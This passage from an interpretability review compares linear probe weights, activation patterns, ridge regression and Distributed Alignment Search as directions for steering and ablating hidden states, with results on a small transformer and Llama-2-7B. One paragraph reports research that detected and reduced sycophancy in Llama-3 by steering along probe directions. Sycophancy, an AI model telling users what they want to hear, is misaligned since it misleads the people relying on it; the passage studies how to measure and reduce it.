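A probe can even give the larger weight to an activation that carries no signal. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two sensors that record brain activity. Only the first sensor's average reading differs between the two classes, but the sensors' noise is correlated. On its own, the first sensor has a correlation of 0.83 with the label, and the second has 0.04. The best combination gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first and reaches a correlation of 0.92.

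The remedy is to convert the weights w into a pattern, which describes how the hidden state changes with the probe's output. For a single probe, the pattern is

q = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

where Σ is the activation covariance. In the example with two sensors, q lies entirely along the first sensor, as it should.

The conversion also removes the extra weight that least squares gives to low-variance directions, because multiplying the least-squares weight c/σ² by Σ leaves only c. For a yes/no feature, the pattern of a least-squares probe therefore points along the difference of means. Even when a probe's weights predict the feature accurately, its pattern is a more sensible direction for changing the hidden state.

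*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) tested this on image classifiers by adding artificial concepts, such as a timestamp, to images and measuring how each concept changed the hidden state. Patterns aligned better with the measured change than the weights of a linear classifier did, in all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network and on three datasets. The weights were better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

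Like a difference of means, a pattern also picks up any other features that correlate with the label.

### Changing the hidden state

Researchers can steer the network by adding a multiple of the direction to the hidden state, ablate the direction by removing the hidden state's component along it, or replace that component with the one from another input. Steering shows that the network can respond to the direction, and ablation tests whether its normal behaviour depends on it.

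Subtracting a direction and ablating it can give different results. In Llama-3, a difference of means and a cross-validated logistic probe both detected sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, with a ranking score of at least 0.91. Subtracting increasing amounts of either direction steadily reduced sycophancy. Ablating the difference of means also reduced it, but ablating the logistic direction had no clear effect.

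Results from other ablations vary. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that removing probe directions from a network that solves Sudoku and mazes had about as little effect as removing the same number of random directions. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing the direction of a truth probe flipped a language model's behaviour on 18% of statements, while removing random features from a sparse autoencoder flipped it on fewer than 1%.

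A random direction is a fair control only if removing it changes the hidden state by a similar amount. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), the learned directions accounted for 1.6 to 4.8% of the total variance and random ones for 0.05 to 0.26% on average, so removing a random direction was a much smaller change. For experiments that replace one hidden state with another, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes a better control, adding a perturbation of the same length. That perturbation had almost no effect on which candidate answer the model mentioned next.

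A network may use a direction even if ablating it doesn't change the output, because the same information may reach the output by another route. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a network copies its input to two units and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Setting one unit to 0 never changes the output, though the network uses both.

### Least squares, ridge and Distributed Alignment Search

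Emneby and colleagues used interventions to compare probes that differ only in their ridge penalty. Their small transformer has four layers and 64 activations per hidden state. The ideal observer's three probabilities determine exactly what the predictions for the next symbol should be, so the researchers could check the network's output after an intervention against those predictions.

The three probabilities sum to 1, so a probe for them reads a plane rather than a single direction. The researchers moved the hidden state within that plane by the smallest amount that produced the desired change in the probe's reading, then compared the network's predictions with the ideal ones. They used 496 target beliefs and three starting points.

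For Llama-2-7B, they took 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and probed the last token of the name at layer 8. The digit that comes next gives the decade of birth. Weighting the digits from 0 to 9 by the model's probabilities gives an expected decade, which the researchers tried to change by swapping information between two people:

new h = h_base + (vᵀh_source − vᵀh_base)·v

Here v is a unit vector along the direction being tested. The swap gives the base person's hidden state the source person's value along v and leaves the components perpendicular to v unchanged. If the model relies on v for birth year, the expected decade should move towards the source's. The intervention loss is the average squared distance between the expected decade after the swap and the source's.

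They used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) as a benchmark. DAS finds a direction by gradient descent on the intervention loss, without being trained to predict the feature. For ridge, they fitted about a dozen penalties and reported the one with the lowest intervention loss.

| Model | Method | Prediction error | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
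| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

Least squares has the lowest prediction error on both models because the errors were measured on the full datasets. Its intervention loss on Llama was the same as with no intervention, while ridge and DAS roughly halved the loss. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always within 3 degrees of perpendicular, so an angle of 26 degrees is a close match between methods with such different objectives.

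On Llama, the direction ridge chose had little overlap with the top principal direction, which had far higher variance, so ridge did not succeed simply by following variance. Raising the penalty further made the intervention loss worse. Other work also suggests that high variance is a poor indicator of what a network uses. In the instruction-tuned models studied in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), the direction that determines the next token was, on average, nearly perpendicular to the highest-variance directions. At the final layer, the angle was still 73 to 82 degrees.

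Most of the least-squares weight was on directions that had almost no effect on the output when swapped individually. In the small transformer, 91.5% of the squared weight was on one direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, and the variation along it may be little more than rounding error.

That extreme case also shows why the choice between weights and patterns matters. On both models, Emneby and colleagues moved the hidden state along the probe's weights. Haufe and colleagues note that a pattern generally differs from the pseudoinverse of the weights, which is the formula behind the steering on the small transformer. A swap along the pattern would be

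new h = h_base + (wᵀh_source − wᵀh_base)·q

This also gives the probe the same reading as the source, but it changes the hidden state in the way that normally accompanies that reading. The network might respond to this change even if the probe was fitted by least squares. The experiments therefore show that least-squares weights are bad directions for interventions, but not that the network makes no use of the feature the probe reads.

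### How far each swap moves the hidden state

Some of the gap between the methods comes from the test itself. A swap copies a naturally occurring value, and these values hardly differ along a low-variance direction. A swap typically moves the hidden state by √2 times the standard deviation along the direction. On Llama, that is about 0.2 along the least-squares direction, 2.8 along the ridge direction and 4.1 along the DAS direction. On the small transformer, the same change in the probe's output moves the hidden state roughly 20,000 times as far with ridge as with least squares.

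Small movements could explain the small effects if the network were equally sensitive in every direction. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, found something close to this in GPT-2. Random nudges of equal size along each of the 768 principal directions changed the next-token probabilities by about the same amount, averaged over tokens. Salfati concludes that a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by the network's sensitivity to it. But Salfati counted any change in the output, so the model's predictions of a birth year could still be much more sensitive to some directions than others.

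The closest Emneby and colleagues come to a reply is a restricted search on Llama. They used DAS to look for the most effective direction among combinations of the 100 principal directions with the largest least-squares weights, and found none that had a real effect. A similar search on the small transformer, covering seven directions with over 99.9% of the squared weight, also found none.

These searches rule out the possibility that the directions work only in combination, at least for the part of the probe they cover, which on Llama is 34.8% of the squared weight. The searches don't solve the distance problem, because a combination of low-variance directions also has low variance, so a natural swap along it is still small.

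The published losses provide a little evidence about the model's sensitivity to each direction. If a unit of movement along the least-squares direction changed the expected decade as much as a unit along the ridge direction, and swaps along both tracked birth year equally well, the least-squares loss would be 13.1 or lower by a rough linear estimate. The actual loss was 13.7, the same as without an intervention, so the model is probably also less sensitive to each unit of movement along the least-squares direction.

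Reporting the effect per unit of movement would test this directly. One way is to divide each change in the output by the distance the swap moved the hidden state. Another is to take the gradient of the output with respect to the hidden state and compute its inner product with the unit direction, which is the sensitivity measure Pahde and colleagues use. Either result needs to be compared with the same measure for random directions at the same layer.

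A natural swap measures how much the usual variation along a direction affects the output, while the effect per unit measures how strongly the output responds to a change of a given size. The network studied by Lampinen and colleagues used low-variance features, and a small change to those features was enough to flip its output. Any low-variance direction that a network uses should likewise have a large effect per unit. If the network ignores the direction, both measurements should be low.

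It would be a mistake to enlarge the swaps until a low-variance direction has an effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed that replacing the component along a direction can activate pathways the network doesn't normally use, and Emneby and colleagues chose natural values partly to limit that risk. Small nudges are safer, but their effects should be measured rather than inferred from the probe's coefficient. For selected sparse autoencoder directions, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* reports that the effect attributable to a one-unit edit was a few percent of the probe coefficient.

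The comparison includes only one language model, Llama-2-7B, and both targets are numerical, whereas most probes classify. Even the best directions gave only partial control. After a swap, the expected decade typically differed from the source's by 2.7 decades with ridge and 2.5 with DAS, compared with 3.7 without intervention. The researchers also used the same data to choose the ridge penalty and measure its intervention loss, but they tried only about a dozen penalties, so this probably made little difference.

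Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by intervention loss, which makes sense when the goal is to change the model's behaviour. Held-out accuracy is a better criterion for someone who only needs to read the feature, because the ridge probe that worked best for interventions on the small transformer had more than ten times the held-out error of least squares.
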